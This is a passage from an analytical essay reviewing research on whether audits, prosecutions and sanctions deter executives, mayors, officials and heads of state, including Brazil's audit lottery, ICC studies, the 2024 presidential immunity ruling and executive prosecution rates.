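Both studies concern civil cases. A criminal charge against a colleague is much more frightening than an SEC lawsuit, so these results may understate how much a prosecution would deter other executives. But prosecutions are also much rarer, which gives executives fewer cases to learn from.

### Tax audits of high earners

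Tax records provide unusually good evidence about wealthy individuals because people file a return every year, so tax authorities can see whether an audit changes what they report. Boning, Hendren and colleagues studied audits by the US Internal Revenue Service in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023). They found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of the income distribution raised more than $12 in revenue, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

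Most of that money came from higher tax payments after the audit. The researchers studied audits that the tax authority had assigned at random, and found that the later increase in payments was worth at least three times what the first audit recovered. This is specific deterrence, or something close to it. Some people may have paid more because the auditor had explained a rule to them, rather than because they feared another audit.

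The later increase was fairly similar in proportion across income groups, which counts against the idea that richer people can ignore enforcement. But an audit has already happened, unlike most threatened prosecutions. It also rarely leads to a criminal charge, and its usual penalty is money, which should matter less to a rich person than to a poor one. High earners respond anyway, which suggests that direct experience of being checked has a strong effect even when the sanction is mild. However, the top tenth of earners includes many dentists and middle managers, and a billionaire with a team of tax lawyers may respond differently.

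### Settlements and guilty pleas

Companies facing criminal charges usually plead guilty or enter a deferred prosecution agreement. Critics say the agreements let companies buy their way out of conviction, while the Justice Department has defended them as a way to reform corporate culture. Syrena Shirley's 2023 working paper, *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, compares guilty pleas with deferred prosecution agreements.

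Shirley collected 212 settlements between US public companies and federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2018. Of these, 85 were guilty pleas and 127 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements, which she treated as one group. Financial penalties averaged $88 million for guilty pleas and $71 million for the agreements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

She then compared each company's yearly likelihood of several kinds of misconduct before and after its first settlement. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

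| Misconduct after settlement | Agreement, all crimes | Guilty plea, all crimes | Agreement, financial crimes | Guilty plea, financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to another federal case | −14* | +2 | −18* | −21 |
| SEC action over accounts | −8* | 0 | −10 | +8 |
| Violation of other regulations | +7 | 0 | +9* | +15* |

Companies with agreements thus seemed less likely to commit serious offences again, but more likely to break other regulations. Shirley suggests that the internal reforms that agreements usually require may explain the first result, but her further tests offer little support for this. Agreements that required a compliance programme, a compliance officer or an independent monitor did not have significantly better results than those without these requirements. Shirley also cites research by Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, who found that companies with a monitor committed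 fewer regulatory violations during the monitorship and more after it ended. The companies apparently behaved better while they were being monitored, but did not change their culture.

For financial crimes, the cases most relevant to executives who commit fraud or pay bribes, the type of settlement made no clear difference to whether a company offended again. The estimated fall in reoffending was about the same for both groups, but the estimate for guilty pleas was very imprecise because there were only 18.

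The two groups were also very different from the start. Companies with agreements were much larger on average, and prosecutors settled 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases with agreements but 30 of 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. Prosecutors may have offered agreements to companies that had already begun to reform, in which case the agreements would explain little of the better record afterwards. Shirley acknowledges that prosecutors do not publish their reasons for these choices, and she describes her findings as associations, not effects.

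Her measure of repeat offending creates a further problem. It marks each year in which a company committed an offence that prosecutors later charged, and it appears to include the first offence. Every company in the sample had committed one, so measured offending would probably have fallen somewhat after the settlement anyway. The fall would also look larger after a bribery scheme that had lasted for years than after a single chemical spill. This difference alone could make agreements look better than guilty pleas when all types of crime are analysed together.

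Neither form of settlement reliably stopped companies from offending again. Twenty-two companies had more than one settlement between 2001 and 2018, and the bank JPMorgan had four. Since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a main argument for agreements has been that a conviction can destroy a company, but Shirley cites a study by Markoff that found no conviction between 2001 and 2010 had put a company out of business. If companies come to believe that they would survive a conviction, the threat of one should deter them less.

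Prosecuting a company can still harm its chief executive. Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, cited by Shirley, found that chief executives were more likely to leave in the year when prosecutors charged or settled with their company. They found no evidence of pay cuts for those who stayed. Losing the job is an informal sanction, but it is much less severe than a personal conviction, and the executive may leave with most of the money earned during the offence.

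### What the reviews of corporate deterrence found

Individual studies can give a misleading picture if researchers mostly publish those that find an effect. A meta-analysis tries to correct for this by collecting all the research on a question, including unpublished work, and calculating average effects. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of legal strategies against corporate crime in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, which they grouped by type of intervention, research design and whether the offenders were individuals, companies or areas.

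Of the 40 resulting categories, only 19 had enough data to calculate an average. Most of the averages showed less offending with the intervention but were not statistically significant, and a few showed more offending. New laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies and areas, but only in studies that made comparisons at a single point in time, which cannot show whether the law came before the good behaviour. Results for punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions, leaned towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant.

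Regulatory policy, which included inspections and the resources available to a regulator, performed best, with a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. Simpson and colleagues also found larger effects in older studies and in those with weaker methods, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence across the field came from poor research design.

For a second analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers narrowed the material to 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single interventions, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of interventions had a consistent and significant effect on both individuals and companies.

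In the 2014 analysis, regulatory policy seemed to affect individuals but not companies, whereas in the 2016 analysis it significantly affected companies. The researchers drew on much of the same literature, so the difference probably comes more from which studies they included and how they grouped them than from new evidence. This disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

Schell-Busey and colleagues conclude that consistent inspections, together with cooperation or education, may have a substantial effect, and that a mixture of measures will probably work best. They connect this with "responsive regulation", an approach John Braithwaite has long advocated, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions if a company does not cooperate. Prosecution is then valuable largely because the threat of it gives companies a reason to respond to the earlier,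 milder steps, so a study of prosecution alone would miss much of its effect.

Combined measures may work simply because they amount to more enforcement. A regulator that inspects, warns and fines a company does more than one that only inspects it. To find out whether the combination itself matters, researchers would have to compare it with a single measure that took the same effort.

These reviews do not show that punishment fails to deter executives. An average may be statistically insignificant because there are too few good studies, and the researchers counted many minor regulatory breaches alongside serious crimes. They also included surveys of what people said they would do. Most importantly, Simpson and colleagues defined corporate crime as an offence committed on a company's behalf, and left out offences that people commit mainly for themselves. Their definition covers a manager who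 fixes prices to meet a sales target, but not a founder who takes customers' money.

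## Evidence from politicians, officials and heads of state

Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery. Because the choice was random, the audits provide the best causal evidence that people in office steal less when they fear legal consequences. The evidence on presidents and other national leaders is much weaker, because there are few of them and they can often influence the courts that might try them.

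### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazilian municipalities receive millions of dollars a year in federal money for schools, health care and sanitation, and the mayor and a local council decide how to spend it. Corruption usually involves rigged purchasing, fake receipts or inflated invoices. After each draw, the federal comptroller's office sent 10 to 15 auditors to each chosen municipality for one or two weeks to check accounts and inspect building works. The office published their reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the police and the local council.

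Researchers can measure corruption this way only when auditors look for it, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, relied on municipalities that the lottery had picked more than once. In each round between 2006 and 2013, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Those audited before had about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption. Ordinary mismanagement, such as badly kept documents, did not fall, which suggests that the audits affected deliberate wrongdoing more than competence.

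Both groups had the same actual chance of an audit in that round, so the difference probably came from what mayors believed their chance was. Mayors could not know how many lotteries the government would hold during their term, and those who had already been audited had reason to think another audit was likely.

News of audits in neighbouring municipalities had a similar effect. Avis and colleagues found that in municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional neighbour that had been audited lowered corruption by 7.5 percent. Without local media, neighbours' audits made no measurable difference. This is good evidence of general deterrence, and it shows that deterrence depends heavily on potential offenders hearing about enforcement.

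The audits also raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown on corruption or a court judgment against the mayor by half a percentage point, a relative increase of about 20 percent. Most of the increase came in municipalities with their own court.

Avis and colleagues could not rule out that mayors had learned to hide corruption better, but they found no shift among embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices after an audit, and no movement of spending into areas where corruption was less common. Mayors also could not predict which programmes the next auditors would examine.

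### Fear of the law and fear of the voters

An audit can reduce corruption because voters remove a dishonest mayor, or because the mayor fears losing the next election or facing legal action. To separate these explanations, Avis and colleagues first looked at mayors who were audited twice in a single term. Voters had no chance to replace these mayors between audits, yet corruption in their municipalities was 12.7 percent lower than in municipalities without an earlier audit.

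The effect of audits did not differ significantly between first-term and second-term mayors, or between mayors likely and unlikely to seek higher office. Second-term mayors could not stand again, so audits should have affected them less if fear of losing office explained the result. The estimates were imprecise, however, and do not rule out a sizeable electoral effect.

They then built a model in which a mayor decides how much to steal, given the risks of legal action and of voters finding out. By removing one risk at a time from the model, they estimated that the legal risk from audits lowered corruption by 13.8 percent and the electoral risk lowered it by 5.3 percent. The legal risk therefore accounted for about 72 percent of the total reduction and the electoral risk for 28 percent. Replacing corrupt mayors with better ones contributed less than 1 percent.

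The 72 percent figure covers all the consequences that the model classes as "legal", which means everything except losing votes, including damage to a mayor's reputation. The court judgments in the data were civil findings of misconduct, which barred a mayor from public office for at least five years. The study shows that officials respond to consequences outside elections, but not how much of that response comes from fear of a criminal sentence.

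The model also makes a prediction about severity, but the prediction follows largely from an assumption, because the researchers did not observe mayors facing different penalties. The model predicts that a 10 percent increase in penalties would reduce corruption by almost 10 percent, about as much as doubling the chance of an audit would for a second-term mayor. Its formula assumes that the effort a second-term mayor puts into stealing is inversely proportional to the part of the penalty that grows with the theft.

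The evidence that certainty deters is stronger. In 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. The threat had no detectable effect on the quality of health services.

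### When officials can predict the audit

Since the 1950s, Puerto Rico has audited its municipalities in a fixed order, so mayors can anticipate when auditors will come. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compared municipalities whose audit reports came out before an election with those whose reports came out afterwards. Corruption was about 67 percent lower when the report was due before the vote, according to Avis and colleagues' summary.

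The improvement did not last. By the next round of audits, these municipalities were as corrupt as the others, although their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who responded to scrutiny but could still be corrupted. A mayor who behaved well while voters were watching gained a reputation that made later corruption safer.

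Auditing one town may also increase corruption in neighbouring towns. In Puerto Rico, reported corruption rose by 51 percent in places where two-thirds of the adjoining municipalities had a well-timed audit, according to the draft paper *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023). This is the opposite of the Brazilian result. One possible reason is that Puerto Rico's audits follow a fixed schedule, so mayors learn little about their own risk when auditors visit the town next door, whereas Brazilian mayors were still learning how often audits happened.

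According to the Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?*, government auditors in Chile checked auctions more than twice as heavily as contracts awarded directly to a supplier, and purchasing officers responded by holding fewer auctions. Competition fell, and later contracts went more often to firms that already had government business. Awarding a contract directly is not necessarily corrupt, but it gives an official more freedom to favour a friend. The underlying study, *Distortion by Audit*, found that officers considered formal sanctions fairly rare but still feared the overall consequences, including harm to their careers and reputations.

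Someone has to impose informal sanctions of this kind. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that senior civil servants who worked under Brazil's mayors tended to keep their jobs after audits uncovered corruption, even though the law allowed severe penalties. The same audits were effective at removing corrupt politicians.

### Trials of leaders for atrocities

Until the 1970s, a head of state who ordered torture or murder had almost no chance of facing a court, unless the country lost a war. Prosecutions have since become common enough to allow a rough test of deterrence at the top of government. Between January 1990 and June 2008, countries and international courts prosecuted 43 heads of state for human rights crimes, according to a count that Kim and Sikkink cite.

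In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Kim and Sikkink (2010) studied 100 countries that had recently become democratic, emerged from civil war or been founded. They scored repression from 0 to 8, based on reports of torture, summary execution, disappearances and political imprisonment. They counted a country as having a prosecution in any year when a state official faced consequences such as arrest, detention or trial for these crimes, even without a conviction.

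Kim and Sikkink found that countries with prosecutions were less repressive afterwards, and those with more years of prosecutions were less repressive still. Repression was also lower in countries whose neighbours held trials. The researchers controlled for democracy, war, wealth and population, and compared each country with itself over time.

The results are only associations. A new government may be able to try the old regime's torturers because the army has already lost its power, and a weaker army would reduce repression with or without a trial. The measure also counts a year with one trial of a prison guard the same as a year with two hundred trials of generals, so it provides little evidence about heads of state.

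Truth commissions, which investigate past abuses but do not punish anyone, were also associated with improvements in human rights. Kim and Sikkink infer that trials work partly by establishing that such abuses are wrong. In a follow-up article, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012), they found that even prosecutions without a conviction were associated with better conditions. This is consistent with the idea that arrest and disgrace alone deter powerful people, but a change of government could equally explain both the trials and the improvements.

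The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when their own country will not or cannot. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, examined 101 countries with a history of civil war and 264 rebel groups between 1989 and 2011. They counted the civilians whom governments or rebels had killed deliberately, and looked for changes in that number when a country joined the court, when the court's prosecutor opened more cases, and when a country strengthened its own laws against these crimes.

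Another researcher later found duplicate entries in the data on rebels, and Jo and Simmons published a correction in 2017. The table combines the original results for governments with the corrected ones for rebels, converted from the published coefficients.

| Change | Killings by governments | Killings by rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Country joins the court | 47 percent fewer | About 70 percent more |
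| One more action by the prosecutor each year | 43 percent fewer | About 11 percent fewer, weak evidence |
| National law one step stronger | 39 percent fewer | No clear effect |

Governments have more to lose from international disgrace than most rebel groups do, and the effect of joining the court was stronger in countries that relied on foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights organisations. Jo and Simmons call this social deterrence, meaning the fear of informal sanctions, which for a country are the loss of aid, support or legitimacy.

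But countries choose whether to join the court, and a government that has already decided to stop killing civilians has less to fear from joining. Statistical matching of similar countries can only partly correct for this. The measure of the prosecutor's activity counts cases worldwide, so it is the same for every country in a given year. Anything else that reduced violence worldwide at the same time could therefore look like an effect of the court. Dancy (2024) finds scholars still divided over whether international courts deter atrocities, make no difference or increase violence.

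### Leaders who are afraid to leave office

A threat of prosecution may prevent a leader's first crime but make a leader who has already committed crimes more dangerous. Suppose a president responsible for mass killings has a 2 percent chance of trial while in office and a 30 percent chance after stepping down. The threat then mainly penalizes leaving office, so the president may rig an election or continue a civil war to stay in power. Further crimes would add little to an already severe punishment.

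Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri have argued that international prosecutions can discourage bargaining between warring parties and rule out amnesties that might bring peace. Jo and Simmons replied in 2016 that there was practically no systematic evidence for this. They also thought it inconsistent to call the International Criminal Court too weak to deter crime but strong enough to prolong wars.

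That second reply is unconvincing because the two claims can apply to different people. A general planning a first massacre may doubt that the court will ever act, while one who already faces an arrest warrant can hardly ignore it. Jo and Simmons cite Michael Gilligan's theoretical argument that the court deters leaders by leaving them fewer countries to flee to. If so, the court also makes it harder to persuade a dictator to step down by offering exile, which has sometimes worked.

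The objection to prosecuting leaders is strongest when their cooperation could still end a war. It is much weaker for a mayor or minister in a stable democracy, who must leave office when their term ends or voters remove them.

### Presidential immunity in the United States

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that former presidents have some immunity from criminal prosecution. The case arose from a federal indictment that accused Donald Trump of conspiring to overturn the result of the 2020 election. Trump pleaded not guilty. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, set different rules for different acts:

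- Acts within a president's core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons, have absolute immunity.
- Other official acts have at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors must show that bringing the case would not endanger the authority and functions of the executive branch.
- Unofficial acts have no immunity.

Courts may not examine a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. Prosecutors also generally may not use protected acts as evidence of an unprotected crime. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the majority opinion, rejected the rule on evidence because it could make bribery hard to prove.

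In Becker's formula, absolute immunity reduces the probability of conviction to zero, however strong the evidence, so the length of the possible sentence makes no difference. For unofficial acts, the limits on evidence lower the chance of conviction, and arguments about what was official delay the trial.

The ruling left several questions open. The Supreme Court gave Trump absolute immunity for his discussions with Justice Department officials, but left lower courts to decide whether other alleged acts, such as pressing state officials about the results, were official. They never did, because the special counsel dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, under a department policy against prosecuting a sitting president. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether immunity for other official acts is absolute or only presumptive. It did not give immunity to aides who carry out a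 criminal order, although the president could pardon them for federal crimes.

Roberts argued that a president who feared prosecution might hesitate to make bold decisions the country needed, and that each new president might prosecute the last. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that earlier presidents had believed they could face prosecution and had still governed boldly. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the ruling weakened the law as a deterrent to future presidents.

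No study can settle this directly, since no former U.S. president had faced criminal charges before 2023. The Brazilian evidence gives the dissenters some support. A second-term president resembles a second-term mayor, who cannot run again but still seems to respond to legal risk. Without that risk, the main restraints on a president are impeachment and concern for reputation.

Roberts's worry also has some basis, since the Chilean purchasing officers changed lawful behaviour to avoid scrutiny. But a narrower immunity could have protected difficult decisions about war or diplomacy while still letting courts ask whether a president acted for a corrupt purpose.

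### Who prosecutes corrupt officials now

Officials without immunity are at risk only if someone is able and willing to prosecute them. After the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, the Justice Department created the Public Integrity Section to pursue corrupt officials at every level of government and advise the regional US Attorneys' offices. The section had 36 lawyers when Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to The Week's *Is Trump's Justice Department giving up on corruption?* Five months later, Caribbean Focus reported that the section had five lawyers and had lost its authority to file new cases.

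NOTUS later counted only two lawyers, too few to advise the 94 regional offices on building cases. In May 2026, Michigan Public quoted a critic who said a "resource drain" across the department was making corruption cases harder to pursue, even for agents still willing.

Corruption prosecutions have continued. The US Attorney's office in Manhattan charged a former police commander with bribery offences in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Holding Corrupt Public Officials Accountable*. Bribery was the most common lead charge in TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026). But TRAC's list also includes mail theft, so its totals are a poor guide to the risk of prosecution that a senator or cabinet member faces.

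The department has also built a new National Fraud Enforcement Division, which planned to have about 500 lawyers and other staff by late August 2026. One of its sections has "Public Trust" in its name, and bribery and self-dealing are among its priorities. King & Spalding's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Is Open for Business* (2026) explains that the division will focus on fraud against government programmes and public funds. It may well catch contractors who bribe purchasing officers, but it looks less suited to replacing a unit that specialised in politicians.

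If American officials learn from enforcement news as Brazilian mayors did, the section's decline has probably lowered the risk they perceive. Nobody has yet measured whether corruption has risen as a result.

### Prosecution that follows allegiance

The threat of prosecution deters corruption only to the extent that corruption makes prosecution more likely, so prosecuting more politicians would not necessarily deter more corruption. Suppose that an opposition politician has an 18 percent chance of prosecution if honest and a 20 percent chance if corrupt, while a government supporter has no chance if honest and a 1 percent chance if corrupt. Corruption adds only two percentage points to the opponent's risk and one to the supporter's. The opponent would reduce the risk far more by changing sides than by being honest.

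Selective prosecution weakens deterrence less if the innocent are safe. If prosecutors charge only guilty opponents, the opposition still has a strong reason to obey the law, but the government's allies have very little. In many countries those allies hold most of the power, which gives them the greatest opportunities for corruption.

Kim and Sikkink excluded fully authoritarian countries from their research because an apparent human rights trial there might be a ruler's way of punishing opponents. Their results therefore cannot show that prosecuting leaders works where courts are not independent.

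The same concern arises in the United States. Trump described the cases against him as political persecution, and The Week reported that his Justice Department was pursuing his opponents while cutting its corruption unit. Neither accusation shows that a particular defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with a political motive may still have a sound case and a guilty politician has good reason to call the case political.

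Courts offer limited protection against selective prosecution. A defendant must generally show that prosecutors spared similar people for an improper reason, which is hard to prove without access to the government's files. The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section used to review proposed cases against members of Congress and other officials to keep politics out of them, but according to Caribbean Focus, the department suspended this review in 2025. The loss matters for deterrence as well as fairness, because officials need to believe that they will not be prosecuted if they are honest.

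Brazil's audit lottery avoided much of this difficulty because a mayor's party could not affect the draw. Avis and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no sign of auditors manipulating their reports. Prosecutors and judges still had discretion over how to use the audit evidence, but politicians had not chosen where to collect it. No comparable lottery selects presidents or ministers for investigation.

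## How often executives are charged, convicted and imprisoned

Companies are not investigated at random, so economists have looked for other ways to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. All of its clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, along with investors and journalists, examined the clients' accounts with unusual suspicion. Frauds that had begun under Andersen were therefore more likely to be discovered than frauds at other companies.

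To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that fraud was uncovered at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and 1 percent of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients uncovered every fraud among them, then ordinary scrutiny uncovers only one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that around 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The true detection rate may be lower, because even suspicious auditors miss some frauds. But it would be higher than the estimate if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies.

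### What companies do with the offenders they catch

People inside a company often know about a fraud that the public never hears of. Healy and Serafeim (2016), in *Who Pays for White-Collar Crime?*, studied how companies treat the offenders they discover, using survey data from the accounting firm PwC on 667 companies worldwide that had experienced a white-collar crime in the previous twelve months. Each company described its most serious case, and only 17 percent had reported that crime to a regulator.

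| Cases | Company dismissed the offender | Company took legal action |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78 percent | 40 percent |
| Reported to a regulator | 87 percent | 56 percent |
| Not reported | 76 percent | 37 percent |
| Offender in the United States | 94 percent | 34 percent |
| Offender elsewhere | 77 percent | 40 percent |

Legal action can mean a civil suit, so the share of offenders who were prosecuted was probably even lower. American companies dismissed nearly everyone they caught but were slightly less likely than others to take legal action. Judging by the averages, American companies made up only a small part of the sample, so the figures for them are imprecise.

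Companies punished senior offenders less severely than junior ones. Healy and Serafeim considered two explanations. A company may be protecting its shareholders, since a senior manager is expensive to replace and a scandal involving one attracts more attention from regulators and the press. Or the executives who decide on the punishment may be protecting a friend, or protecting their own reputations because they promoted the offender.

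Two further results support the second explanation. First, only senior men received lighter punishment. Among women, punishment became more severe with seniority, although a productive woman should cost as much to replace as a productive man. Second, senior offenders were also punished more lightly at companies that had discovered several crimes in the past year, where a board concerned for shareholders would have had the most reason to make an example of someone.

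The Norwegian waste company Norsk Gjenvinning had both motives for leniency. After a private equity firm bought it in 2011, the new chief executive found that employees had stolen company property, dumped hazardous waste illegally and falsified accounts. Many people had known, but some offenders brought in valuable customers, others were close to senior managers, and exposure could have shut the company out of municipal contracts for 12 years. The new owners' investigation led the company to dismiss more than half of its line managers and take legal action against some of them. It lost customers and revenue at first, but profits later recovered.

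The survey depends on companies answering honestly, and it probably misses the most relevant cases. A chief executive who commits a crime can often keep the company from officially discovering it or from mentioning it to PwC. The true gap between senior and junior offenders could therefore be wider than the one Healy and Serafeim measured. Companies were also more lenient toward crimes that could appear to serve their interests, such as industrial espionage, than toward theft from the company. So executives who bribe or deceive on the company's behalf have less to fear from their employer than embezzlers do.

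### Managers whom regulators blame for false accounts

Punishment is much more likely once the authorities have publicly named someone. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin tracked all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible for false financial reporting in cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Many also paid fines, lost money on their shares or faced restrictions on future employment.

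Criminal punishment was less common. About 28 percent faced criminal charges and penalties, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. A manager whom the authorities blame for false accounts will therefore probably lose the job but not go to prison. Both figures exclude undiscovered frauds and cases in which the authorities penalised the company without identifying anyone responsible.

### What happens after a referral

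Most white-collar referrals never lead to charges. According to TRAC, prosecutors have charged 30 to 50 percent of them in a typical year since 1986, but only 24 percent in early fiscal 2025, a new low. In the same months, they charged 57 percent of drug referrals and 65 percent of all referrals.

Executives are even less likely than other white-collar suspects to be charged, but they are punished more heavily if they are, according to *Are the scales of justice tipped?*, a working paper by Dain Donelson, Justin Hopkins and Andrea Tillet. The paper, summarised by UVA Darden, the business school where Hopkins teaches, covers more than 7,000 suspected offences that agencies such as the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service had referred to the Justice Department. The records include cases that prosecutors declined, so the researchers could compare executives with other suspects at the charging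 decision as well as at sentencing. They adjusted for characteristics of the defendant and the case, the period and the district.

Prosecutors were 23 percent less likely to charge an executive. Hopkins attributes this to the cost and risk of such cases, which were twice as likely to go to trial and lasted 341 days longer. Losing one is embarrassing, so prosecutors wait for strong evidence such as revealing emails or a whistleblower's testimony. Among people charged, executives were 12 percent more likely to be sentenced to jail. Their sentences were nearly eight months longer, and their fines were higher.

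The researchers conclude that these differences largely cancel out. Suppose, using invented starting rates, that prosecutors charge 40 of every 100 ordinary suspects, and that half of those charged go to prison for an average of 30 months. That makes 20 prisoners and 600 months in total. If both percentages are relative differences, prosecutors would charge about 31 of every 100 executives, and 56 percent of those charged would go to prison. With an average sentence of 38 months, that makes about 17 prisoners and 655 months, so slightly fewer executives would go to prison but total prison time would be similar.

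Donelson and colleagues say that the supposed immunity of executives from prosecution "does not in fact exist". That is a fair description of what happens after a referral, but a person deciding whether to commit fraud also considers the chance of never being referred. If an executive's offence were half as likely as an ordinary employee's to reach prosecutors, equal treatment afterwards would still leave the executive with half the expected penalty. Healy and Serafeim's results suggest that companies do shield senior men, but auditors and journalists watch the heads of public companies more closely than they watch clerks. Donelson and colleagues cannot tell which effect is larger, because every case they studied had already come to light. The insider-trading complaints they also examined, which the SEC filed between 2003 and 2022, have the same limitation.

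The comparison after referral has weaknesses too. Agencies may refer executives on thinner evidence than other suspects because the cases are important, which would explain some of the lower charging rate. Executives may also receive longer sentences because they commit larger frauds, since the federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. And many of the executives in a national sample probably ran small businesses, so the averages may not reflect what happens to heads of large companies.

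Even if the totals are equal, executives face a smaller chance of a heavier sentence. That should deter them less if, as in the earlier theory, most of the harm comes from disgrace and the first months in prison. The heavier sentences are also far shorter than those in famous cases. According to TRAC, the average prison term in fiscal years 1986 to 2024 was 32 months for corporate fraud and 35 months for securities fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried's 25-year sentence is more than eight times as long as either average.

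### Why so few senior people go to prison

The 2008 financial crisis started a long argument about why large corporate scandals so rarely end with senior people in prison. Critics of the Justice Department mostly blame a lack of will or resources. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, argued in a 2014 essay in *The New York Review of Books* that prosecutors had been distracted by other priorities and fallen into the habit of pursuing companies instead of individuals. The journalist Jesse Eisinger argued in *The Chickenshit Club* (2017) that prosecutors had become too afraid of losing trials and too comfortable with settlements.

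Coffee puts more emphasis on resources. He would let enforcement agencies hire outside lawyers for a share of whatever they recover, which would, at no cost to the public, give the agencies expertise they lack. He would also pay whistleblowers, because he thinks buying information is cheaper than extracting it through litigation. Finally, he would reward companies and their executives for giving evidence against each other.

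Research on repeat offenders supports the critics' view that penalties on companies are not enough. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) found that repeat offending by public companies was rising. The repeat offenders were much larger than other offending companies but paid smaller fines relative to their market value and revenue. The paper therefore recommends that authorities consider penalizing guilty individuals and the top executives who make their crimes possible.

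Buell agrees that more convictions would deter more crime and the government should spend more on these cases. But he thinks the critics greatly underestimate how hard it is to convict anyone. He collected more than 100 enforcement actions, most of them criminal, from three financial scandals: the sale of mortgage-backed securities before and after the 2008 crash, the manipulation of benchmark interest rates, and the manipulation of currency rates. Nearly 60 criminal actions produced only 13 prison sentences. He also examined four industrial scandals, at BP, General Motors, Volkswagen and Boeing, where more than a dozen prosecutions had led to one prison sentence by 2024.

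Buell contrasts these results with a federal conviction rate close to 100 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a defendant can be convicted without going to prison. Of 42 people prosecuted in the United States and Britain over benchmark interest rates, 20 were convicted, at least at first, but only nine served time. Still, 11 acquittals and 15 dismissals is a very poor record by the standards of federal prosecutors. The record has worsened since Buell wrote, because Britain's Supreme Court quashed two of the convictions in 2025.

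#### Divided knowledge and professional approval

Senior executives may know only the outline of a transaction, so prosecutors often have to charge the traders or junior managers whose conduct and intentions they can prove. Jurors may see these defendants as scapegoats for their superiors, and the defendants may have no evidence against those superiors. Kareem Serageldin, a manager at Credit Suisse who pleaded guilty to concealing losses on mortgage-backed securities, had tried to hide the scheme from the executives above him. He had also written emails that amounted to a confession, which few executives do.

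Approval from lawyers and accountants can make executives even harder to convict. Before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, it used transactions called Repo 105 to look less indebted. Lehman in effect borrowed more than $100 billion against its assets, but recorded the transactions as sales. Professional advisers had approved the method, and under federal law a person who relies on such advice in good faith does not intend to defraud anyone. To convict a senior executive, prosecutors would have needed evidence that the executive knew the advice was wrong. After a major investigation, SEC officials concluded that they could not win even a civil case.

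Coffee disagrees, and thinks a reasonably aggressive prosecutor could have charged senior Lehman officers. Buell replies that Coffee does not explain how the prosecutor would have overcome the advisers' approval. Rakoff answered problems of this kind by pointing to wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoid confirming it. The doctrine could work against an executive who ignored obvious warnings, but it is less useful against one who asked experts and was told a transaction was lawful, unless the executive had misled the experts or chosen them for their willingness to agree.

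#### Proof of intent

The case of two Deutsche Bank traders shows that a conviction can be uncertain even when the conduct is on record. Libor was a benchmark interest rate that banks used to price trillions of dollars of transactions. Every day, a panel of large banks submitted the rates at which they could borrow from other banks, and the administrator averaged the middle submissions. Traders whose profits depended on Libor asked colleagues, often in recorded messages, to move their bank's submission slightly up or down.

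Deutsche Bank admitted manipulating Libor, and its London subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors charged four employees. Two pleaded guilty and agreed to testify, and in 2018 a jury convicted the other two, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, who supervised trading desks in New York and London. The judge called them minor participants and sent neither to prison.

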